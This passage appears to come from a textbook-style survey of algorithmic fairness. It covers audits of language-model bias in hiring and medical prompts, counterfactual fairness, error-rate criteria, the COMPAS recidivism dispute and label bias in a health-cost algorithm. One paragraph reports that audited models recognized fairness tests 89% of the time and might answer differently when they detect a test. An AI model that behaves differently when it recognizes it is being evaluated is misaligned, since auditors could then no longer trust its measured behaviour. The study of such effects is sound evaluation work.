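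By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gap between racial groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gap above about half a point. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would treat a wide range of applicants.

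### Why the studies disagree

The models differ between studies, but Karvonen and Marks got different results from the same models by changing the prompt. The clean result from a simple prompt did not carry over to a more realistic one, so a company would need to test the prompt it actually uses.

The result can also depend on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied by gender and by racial or ethnic group. Every model gave male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whereas Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favored women in interview decisions. But the male and female versions in the salary study differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. Male versions used words such as "decisive", and female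 versions used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the name line and the wording separately. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

A change meant to signal only race can have different effects depending on the signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The resulting changes in the answers had an average correlation of 0.98 when two prompts used the same kind of signal for different races, but the correlation was only 0.66 when they used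 different signals for the same race. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals produced more favorable answers for Black users and others for White users.

Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite earlier measurements in which six models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when researchers reran the same prompt. A 10% flip rate could therefore be entirely noise. Random flips tend to cancel out, so the net gap is a safer measure of bias toward one group. GPT-3.5-turbo's two-to-one imbalance between White and Black names is hard to explain by noise. Young and Matthews varied patients' race and sex in descriptions of acute pain and compared the results with each model's own instability. Across 24 model configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons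 was significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose for the same White male patient ranging from 6% to 93%.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for, the models identified the obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models always ranked four identical applications with different names as tied, but they did the same when only the applicants' hobbies differed. Such a tie is little evidence of how a model would rank applicants who are not identical. Recognition probably does not explain the whole null result, since Vohra and Ravikiran also found no gap in rankings when they hid the test among applications of varying quality.

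### Counterfactual fairness

A name swap leaves the rest of the résumé alone. But if belonging to another group would have changed where someone lived or which jobs they got, those details would be different too. Kusner and colleagues built this into a criterion called *counterfactual fairness*. A model is counterfactually fair to someone if its output would have the same distribution had the person belonged to another group, after allowing for everything that the group causes:

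Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a person's group would not change the distribution of their score. For a person with features x in group a, this means P(S(G←a) = s | X = x, G = a) = P(S(G←b) = s | X = x, G = a) for every score s and group b, where S(G←b) is the score the person would receive if their group were set to b.

S(G←b) is the score the person would have received with the group set to b. The bar means "given", so both sides concern someone whose actual features are x and whose actual group is a.

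The calculation needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on group membership and on background factors, U, that group membership doesn't affect. The analyst infers a person's background factors from the known features, changes the person's group, and recomputes the features and the score.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, let G be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and let X = U + G be the preference for red. A driver with G = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. If the driver had belonged to the other group, X would have been 2.

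An insurer that sets its price by X alone charges this driver for a preference of 3 instead of 2, so the price is not counterfactually fair. It still passes the flip test, because the insurer never uses the group. To remove the group's influence here, the insurer has to use the group, setting its price by X − G. It then charges for an aggressiveness of 2 in either case, which is counterfactually fair. But this price fails the flip test, because changing G to 0 while leaving X at 3 raises the result from 2 to 3.

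The postcode lender would fail Kusner and colleagues' criterion if group membership affects where people live. A lender that predicted every default correctly could also fail it. If prejudiced employers make members of group B more likely to lose their jobs and default, group membership is a cause of default, and a lender can't meet the criterion by basing decisions on default itself. Kusner and colleagues see this as a strength, because the lender would no longer penalize people for discrimination they suffered elsewhere. But the lender would also lend to some people who will default, and critics object to demographic parity for the same reason.

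"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the approach by predicting first-year grades from the records of 21,790 US law students. The paper assumed that race and sex influence test scores and grades, and estimated the part of each student's record that race and sex do not explain. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.918 or 0.929 with only that part, depending on the causal assumptions.

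Those assumptions are the method's weakness, because infinitely many sets of causal equations can fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable generally could not establish which set is right. Two analysts with the same records can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same lender is fair.

### Can race or sex change while all else stays the same?

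Some critics reject the question behind these tests. Nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop, but Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem is deeper. Calling an action discriminatory partly means judging it wrong, so measuring the "treatment effect of race" cannot detect discrimination by itself. Detecting discrimination also requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

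*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a related argument about causal models. It claims that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so an analyst cannot separate sex from its effects. Suppose a résumé lists a women's college and a career break after childbirth. If the analyst changes only the name and pronouns, the résumé describes a man with a very unusual history. Changing the college and the career break too gives the applicant a different education and work history. The data don't determine which version is the male equivalent of the original applicant.

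Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Swapping names on job applications, for instance, changes the race that an employer perceives. The legal test for discrimination in US employment cases is similar. In a decision quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race and "everything else had been the same". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the focus on perceived race as the predominant view, but question whether the effect of perceived race is equivalent to "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone differently because of their group.

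Another reply, from *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), is to use "backtracking" counterfactuals. The analyst keeps the causal laws intact and works out which earlier circumstances would have had to be different for the person to belong to another group. This avoids the assumption that a social category can change in isolation, but it still requires a causal model.

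The objection weakens counterfactual fairness more than name swaps, because counterfactual fairness depends on a claim about the life someone would have led as a member of another group. An auditor who swaps names can change the name and nothing else, so if the decision changes systematically, the name made a difference. It is unclear, however, whether that difference measures the effect of race. Tonneau and colleagues got conflicting results from names, dialects and explicit statements, which is a reason to report which signal changed instead of a single "effect of race".

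## Comparing errors and predictive accuracy between groups

A flip test shows whether a lender's decision depends on an applicant's group, but not whether the decision was right. An auditor who also knows the true outcomes can look for mistakes by comparing the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay, or their repayment rates among applicants the lender approved. These comparisons can favor different groups. The best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, over a risk score used in American courts, was largely about which comparison matters.

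### Treatment of people with the same outcome

*Separation* requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the score or decision has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that for all groups a and b

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).

This is equalized odds, the requirement of equal true positive and false positive rates, which the original lender satisfies exactly.

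Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, which requires only the equation for Y = 1. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but approval rates for defaulters may differ between groups. If the lender approved 35% of group B's defaulters instead of 20%, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but no longer satisfy separation.

Neither of the standard objections to demographic parity applies to separation. A lender that knew who would repay would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it would satisfy separation whatever the base rates. The careless lender, which approved 500 people in each group but studied only group A's applications, would fail because it approved 75% of group A's repayers and 50% of group B's. Hardt and colleagues also argue that a lender that must equalize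 these rates is itself worse off when it predicts badly for one group, and so has a reason to collect better data on that group.

### Outcomes of people with the same score

*Sufficiency* reverses the order. Among people with the same score, the true outcome must be equally frequent in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s.

For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses *predictive parity* to mean only that the positive predictive values are equal. The original lender meets neither condition. Of the applicants it approves, 85.7% repay in group A and 72.7% in group B. Of those it refuses, 27.3% would have repaid in group A and 14.3% in group B. An approval from this lender is therefore better evidence of creditworthiness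 for a member of group A than for a member of group B.

*Calibration within groups* is stronger than sufficiency, because the score must also be correct as a probability:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s for every score s and group a.

Suppose the lender writes "80% likely to repay" on the file of everyone it approves and "20%" on the file of everyone it refuses. Across both groups, 800 of the 1,000 approved applicants would repay, and so would 200 of the 1,000 refused. The percentages match the repayment rates for the whole population but not within either group.

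A score from 1 to 10 can satisfy sufficiency without being a probability. *Classification* proves that replacing each score with the observed frequency of positive outcomes makes a sufficient score calibrated within groups, so the two properties differ only in how scores are labeled. Many papers use "calibration" to mean sufficiency, including *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which points out that a score equal to one minus the true probability would satisfy this definition, although a lender that relied on it would approve the worst applicants.

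If a score satisfies separation, so does any decision made by applying one threshold to it, but the same is not true of sufficiency. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a calibrated score of at least 70%. In group A, 300 approved applicants score 90% and 100 score 70%, while in group B, 100 score 90% and 300 score 70%. Then 85% of group A's borrowers repay but only 75% of group B's, even though applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group.

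Models often satisfy sufficiency even when developers don't aim for it. *Classification* describes a standard model trained on census data from California, Texas and Florida to predict people's incomes. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, although nobody had adjusted it for that purpose. The best possible score for a given set of features is calibrated for every group those features identify, so a model that comes close to the best score also comes close to calibration.

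### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. The program uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. It gives scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe divides into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

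In *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation for the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They opened with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter received a risk score of 8. A 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions, arrested for shoplifting tools, received a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the claim of bias depended on the investigation's statistics.

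ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as having reoffended if the records showed a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court hearings. The error analysis covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The reporters grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide described both as of interest to supervision agencies.

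| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low risk | 990 | 532 | 1,522 |
| Black, higher risk | 805 | 1,369 | 2,174 |
| White, low risk | 1,139 | 461 | 1,600 |
| White, higher risk | 349 | 505 | 854 |

These counts give the following rates, with "positive" meaning a prediction of reoffending.

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
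| Labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

Both differences in COMPAS's error rates worked against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

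Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the false positive gap. Chouldechova found that it persisted among defendants with few earlier offenses and among those charged only with misdemeanors. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and seriousness of the charge reduced the odds ratio to 1.7.

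Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap would affect penalties if courts gave everyone labeled higher risk a longer one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With an extra penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. This rule is hypothetical. Judges in Broward County saw the scores but made their own decisions, so a "false positive" in these data is a wrong label and not necessarily a wrongful detention.

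A positive prediction helps a loan applicant but harms a defendant assessed by COMPAS, so false positives have different effects in the two settings. In Broward County, the person wrongly classified is harmed, while in lending, a defaulter gets a loan. The lending counterpart of ProPublica's main finding would be a gap in false negative rates, with the bank refusing a larger share of one group's creditworthy applicants. Equal opportunity protects people with the favorable outcome, which for COMPAS means defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, the program labeled 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants as low risk. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity by true positive rates, but Corbett-Davies and Goel describe it as equality of false positive rates because they code the bad outcome as positive.

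### Dividing by the wrong total

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people whose true outcome is negative. The *false discovery rate* instead divides false positives by the number of people with a positive prediction, and equals one minus the positive predictive value. COMPAS wrongly labeled 805 Black and 349 white defendants as higher risk, and which group appears worse off depends on the denominator.

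| False positives divided by | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Everyone labeled higher risk (false discovery rate) | 37% | 41% |
| Everyone scored | 22% | 14% |

The same mistake would make the original lender's false positive rates look unequal. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the false discovery rate is 14% in group A and 27% in group B.

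As of June 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also made this mistake. It defined the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait", which is the false discovery rate. Under this definition, COMPAS would have had a slightly higher "false positive rate" for white defendants. The definition would also make equal false positive rates equivalent to predictive parity, which the entry presents as a rival measure.

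Loose wording causes similar trouble. Harvard's course notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) list the 45% and 23% under the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which could describe any row of the table above. ProPublica wrote that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk and not reoffend. The ratio is close to two only among people who did not reoffend. Among all defendants, it is about 1.5.

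### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that COMPAS was unbiased because it was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labeled higher risk went on to reoffend. ProPublica quoted the company as saying that the figures on wrong predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

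This argument has some merit, though ProPublica stood by its findings. A judge sees the score but cannot know who will reoffend, so the useful question in court is how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend is concerned instead with the chance of being labeled dangerous anyway.

Other researchers confirmed that the scores did well on the kind of measure the company preferred. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. Chouldechova found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate across the whole range of scores. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached a similar result and concluded that ProPublica's report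 relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

The equality was not exact, because 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants labeled low risk reoffended. The z test used earlier for selection rates gives a z of 3.7, so this gap is too large to attribute to chance. It can still be consistent with the finding that individual scores meant much the same in both groups, because the low-risk category contained a different mix of scores for each group. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. The gap also doesn't support ProPublica's argument, since Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label.

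Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. Since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended in these data, no imperfect tool could have equalized the predictive values and both error rates, as proved in a later section. The gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS held Black defendants to a harsher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group can have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold for being labeled risky, or because it has a higher base rate and everyone faces the same threshold. But the gap remains even when predictive values are equal, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labeled higher risk as white defendants who did not.

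### Problems with ProPublica's analysis

Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low and should have counted only scores of 8 or more. ProPublica reached the same conclusion with that cutoff, finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cutoffs. She also cited estimates that missing a future offender costs 2.6 to 15 times as much as a false alarm, which is a reason to set the cutoff low.

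The data has a more serious fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit to only some of the defendants. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, so the dataset contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the figures of 51% and 39% are probably also too high.

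The mistake had little effect on the error rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only from people who did, so including too many reoffenders barely changes either rate as long as the extra ones have scores like the rest. Predictive values are calculated from both kinds of people together, so they are more sensitive to the surplus. If the surplus reoffenders had typical scores, removing them would reduce the positive predictive value for all defendants from 61% to about 52%. The mistake therefore affected the kind of figure that Northpointe relied on more than it affected ProPublica's main finding.

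ProPublica's analysis also had smaller problems. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong. It also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. But *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that, according to Northpointe's response, the data omit several of the factors that COMPAS considers. The regression therefore cannot establish that race, rather than one of the missing factors, accounts for the remaining difference. Everyone in the dispute also used records of arrests and charges as a stand-in for crime, and those records may themselves be unequal between groups.

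### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Even perfect calibration within both groups would have been a weak guarantee that COMPAS treated people fairly, because a score can be calibrated while leaving out facts that would distinguish members of the same group.

For example, the postcode lender from the previous section approves only people in the north of the city, 800 of them in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose that in both groups 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners would repay, and that the lender uses these percentages as scores. The scores are calibrated within each group, and 80% of approved applicants in each group repay. Yet the lender approves 640 of group A's 720 repayers (89%) and only 240 of group B's 520 (46%). If it had considered income and credit history, it might have identified many of the 280 creditworthy southerners it refused in group B. Corbett-Davies and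 Goel use a similar case to show how a bank could practice redlining with calibrated scores.

A decision maker can also favor a group by ignoring information about it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official detains anyone with an estimated risk of at least 30%, whatever their race. For Black defendants, the official uses prior arrests and other details to estimate risks of 10%, 20% or 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores those details and assigns everyone a risk of 20%.

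Suppose that, in the example, 400 of 1,000 Black defendants have a 10% risk of reoffending, 400 have a 20% risk and 200 have a 40% risk, so 200 of them would reoffend. The official detains the 200 with the highest scores, 120 of whom would not have reoffended, and detains none of 1,000 white defendants. The scores are calibrated within each group, the threshold is the same for everyone and the base rates are equal, so none of these checks reveals the discrimination.

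*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) warns that a predictor can be calibrated and still be useless within one population. In the extreme case, the original lender could give everyone in group B a score of 40%, the group's base rate. The score would be perfectly calibrated for group B but would contain no information about which members would repay. With a threshold of one half, the lender would refuse all 400 of the group's repayers.

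An auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether a developer lacked useful information or chose to discard it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the algorithm itself. They knew of no evidence that any organization had deliberately weakened its risk scores, but neglect can also weaken them. Their own model, which used the limited Broward County data and left out race, predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS did. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS.

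A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups but not for another. COMPAS scores corresponded to roughly the same reoffending rates for Black and white defendants, but not for women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would have been too harsh on the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's more general argument that only a perfectly accurate score can be calibrated for every group people belong to.

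An auditor who also compared error rates would notice the postcode lender and the official who released every white defendant. But ignoring information can also make error rates equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel took estimated risks of violent reoffending for Broward County defendants and assumed that a court would detain everyone above 25%. They then made the scores for Black defendants steadily less informative by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The false positive rates for Black and white defendants became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, the Black defendants still detained would no longer be the riskiest ones.

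## What recorded outcomes can hide

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS against records of arrests and charges, because nobody has a record of every crime. Every ground-truth measure depends on recorded outcomes, and errors in those records can make a fair model look biased or hide bias in an unfair one. Even accurate records aren't enough to determine whether the differences between groups are acceptable or what caused them.

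### Wrong labels in the lending example

The original lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly records 100 of group B's 400 repayers as defaulters. The errors affect a quarter of the approved repayers (80 of 320) and a quarter of the refused ones (20 of 80). Group A's records are all correct.

| Group B | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
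|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 320 | 240 |
| Approved, default | 120 | 200 |
| Refused, repay | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, default | 480 | 500 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 28.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 72.7% | 54.5% |

The lender hasn't changed any decisions, but it now seems to violate equalized odds by approving 28.6% of group B's defaulters and only 20% of group A's. The lower predictive value also makes the lender look too generous to group B. If the lender responded by raising its threshold for group B, it would refuse more people who would have repaid. Only the selection rate is unaffected by the bureau's mistakes, because its formula doesn't use outcomes.

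The true positive rate stays at 80% here because the errors are equally common among approved and refused repayers. If the bureau instead misrecorded all 80 refused repayers and nobody else, the measured true positive rate would rise to 100%, and the data would no longer show that the lender had refused creditworthy people in group B.

Systematic errors of this kind are called *label bias*. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a precise definition for labels that result from the true outcome, as a credit record does. Write L for the recorded outcome. The label is unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, L has the same distribution in every group:

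P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for every outcome y.

The bureau's label is biased because it misrecords 25% of repayers in group B and none in group A.

An unbiased label can still distort a comparison of error rates. If the bureau recorded a quarter of the repayers in each group as defaulters, the lender's measured false positive rate would be 36.4% in group A and 28.6% in group B, although the true rate is 20% in both. The errors add approved repayers to the count of approved defaulters, and group A has more repayers. However, the same errors multiply each group's positive predictive value by three quarters, so equal values would stay equal. Mhasawade and colleagues show more generally that a score that satisfies sufficiency for the true outcome also satisfies it for an unbiased label of this kind.

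### Health costs in place of health needs

One of the best-documented cases of label bias involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a program that gave people with complex needs more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile were selected automatically, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

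The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year. It was nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost. At the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and they were also close among patients with the highest scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse results on several other tests. The gap arose from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including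 difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because equally sick patients had unequal costs, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

To estimate how this affected admission to the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

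In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used how healthy patients turned out to be, which isn't known when a model makes its predictions. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the differences were smaller, though still large.

| Label used for training | Black share of highest-risk patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
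|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last two columns show how much of the cost and illness in the test data belonged to the patients each model ranked in the top 3%. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so the developer could not have told from overall accuracy that the choice of label could nearly double the share of Black patients in that group.

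The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the model's inputs or training method.

The number of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap was wider than the study found. Obermeyer and colleagues partly address this by using laboratory results, but those exist only for patients who had the tests.

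### Arrests in place of offenses

Criminal justice has no objective test for who has committed a crime. Arrest records leave out people who offended without being caught and include some who did nothing wrong. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) cites UK reports that Black people were nine times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched, and three times as likely to be arrested. These ratios alone don't prove label bias, which requires comparing people who behaved in the same way. Research on school discipline comes closer to that comparison. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that US schools suspend or expel Black and Latinx children more often than White children for similar behavior. A model trained on suspension records to predict misbehavior would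 learn this difference.

Unequal arrests could change both sides' figures in the COMPAS dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that the Broward County records captured every Black defendant who reoffended but only 80% of the white defendants who did, regardless of their risk scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% | 49% |
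| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 74% |

If arrest records missed enough additional white reoffenders, the difference in base rates between Black and white defendants would almost disappear. Some white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives would have reoffended without being arrested, so the gap in false positive rates would be wider than ProPublica reported. COMPAS would also fail the test that Northpointe preferred, because white defendants labeled higher risk would reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same label. If the records instead missed more of the Black reoffenders, the figures would shift the other way. Which correction is right cannot be determined from the arrest data alone.

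### Detecting biased labels

Hinnefeld and colleagues tested whether the usual fairness measures can detect label bias, using data on how likely US citizens were to sign up for a government service. They created biased labels by counting White people as likely to sign up if their score was at least 0.3, and Black people only if it was at least 0.7. They then trained models on the altered data and applied six measures.

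When the groups' true base rates were equal, most of the measures changed when the researchers biased the labels. When the base rates differed, the measures showed large gaps even with unaltered labels, and most hardly changed when the bias was introduced. An auditor with a single dataset would have no unaltered version to compare it with. Hinnefeld and colleagues call the choice of measure a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the right one depends on what kind of bias the data contain.

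A measured gap can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures, scoring each outline by how closely it overlapped a reference outline. The researchers corrupted the reference outlines but kept the correct ones to check the results. On celebrity photographs, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer with only the corrupted outlines would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

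Biased labels also harm the model itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which switching even a small proportion of labels for a disadvantaged group widened the gap in true positive rates. Training on fewer examples from that group had no clear effect as long as the labels were correct. Collecting more data on a neglected group, a common recommendation, can therefore backfire if the new labels are biased.

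A second label can expose the problem, as the health records did in the hospital study. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if a model violates sufficiency for an unbiased label that depends only on the true outcome, it must also violate sufficiency for the true outcome. But it is hard to know which label is unbiased. If a score is fair when measured by arrests but unfair when measured by convictions, an auditor needs to know how police and courts work to decide which result to believe.

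*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test that compares a model's prediction errors across several outcome variables to check whether the model predicts what it is supposed to. A model that fails may need a different target, regardless of its fairness results. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to also identify who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why a stand-in represents the real goal. Such an audit would have required the hospital algorithm's developer to explain why cost was a good measure of need.

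### The perfect-predictor test

A model that predicts biased labels perfectly also scores perfectly on every ground-truth measure. Suppose a lender could predict the faulty credit records without error. It would approve the 600 people in group A and the 300 in group B whom the bureau lists as repayers. In both groups, the measured true positive rate and positive predictive value would be 100%, and the false positive rate would be zero. In reality, the lender would refuse 100 of group B's 400 creditworthy applicants and none of group A's. Comparing selection rates would at least show a disparity, since the impact ratio would be 0.5.

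Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure *bias preserving* if a model that predicts every label correctly always satisfies it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving. They call a measure *bias transforming* if such a model can violate it, as with demographic parity, conditional independence, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" classifies 13 of the 20 measures in Verma and Rubin's survey as bias preserving. Eleven of these are ground-truth measures. The other two are the flip test and the rule that a model must not use group membership. A perfect predictor satisfies these two only if it can predict without knowing the group.

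Equalized odds is the special case of conditional independence in which W, the respect in which people must be alike, is the recorded outcome. Anyone who uses it therefore accepts that outcome as a legitimate reason for treating people differently, usually without having to say so.

The name "bias preserving" is somewhat misleading, because a model can satisfy these measures whether or not it reproduces the gaps in the data. The original lender satisfies equalized odds with a 12-point gap in selection rates, which is smaller than the 20-point gap in base rates. A lender that approved everyone would also satisfy equalized odds, with no gap in selection rates.

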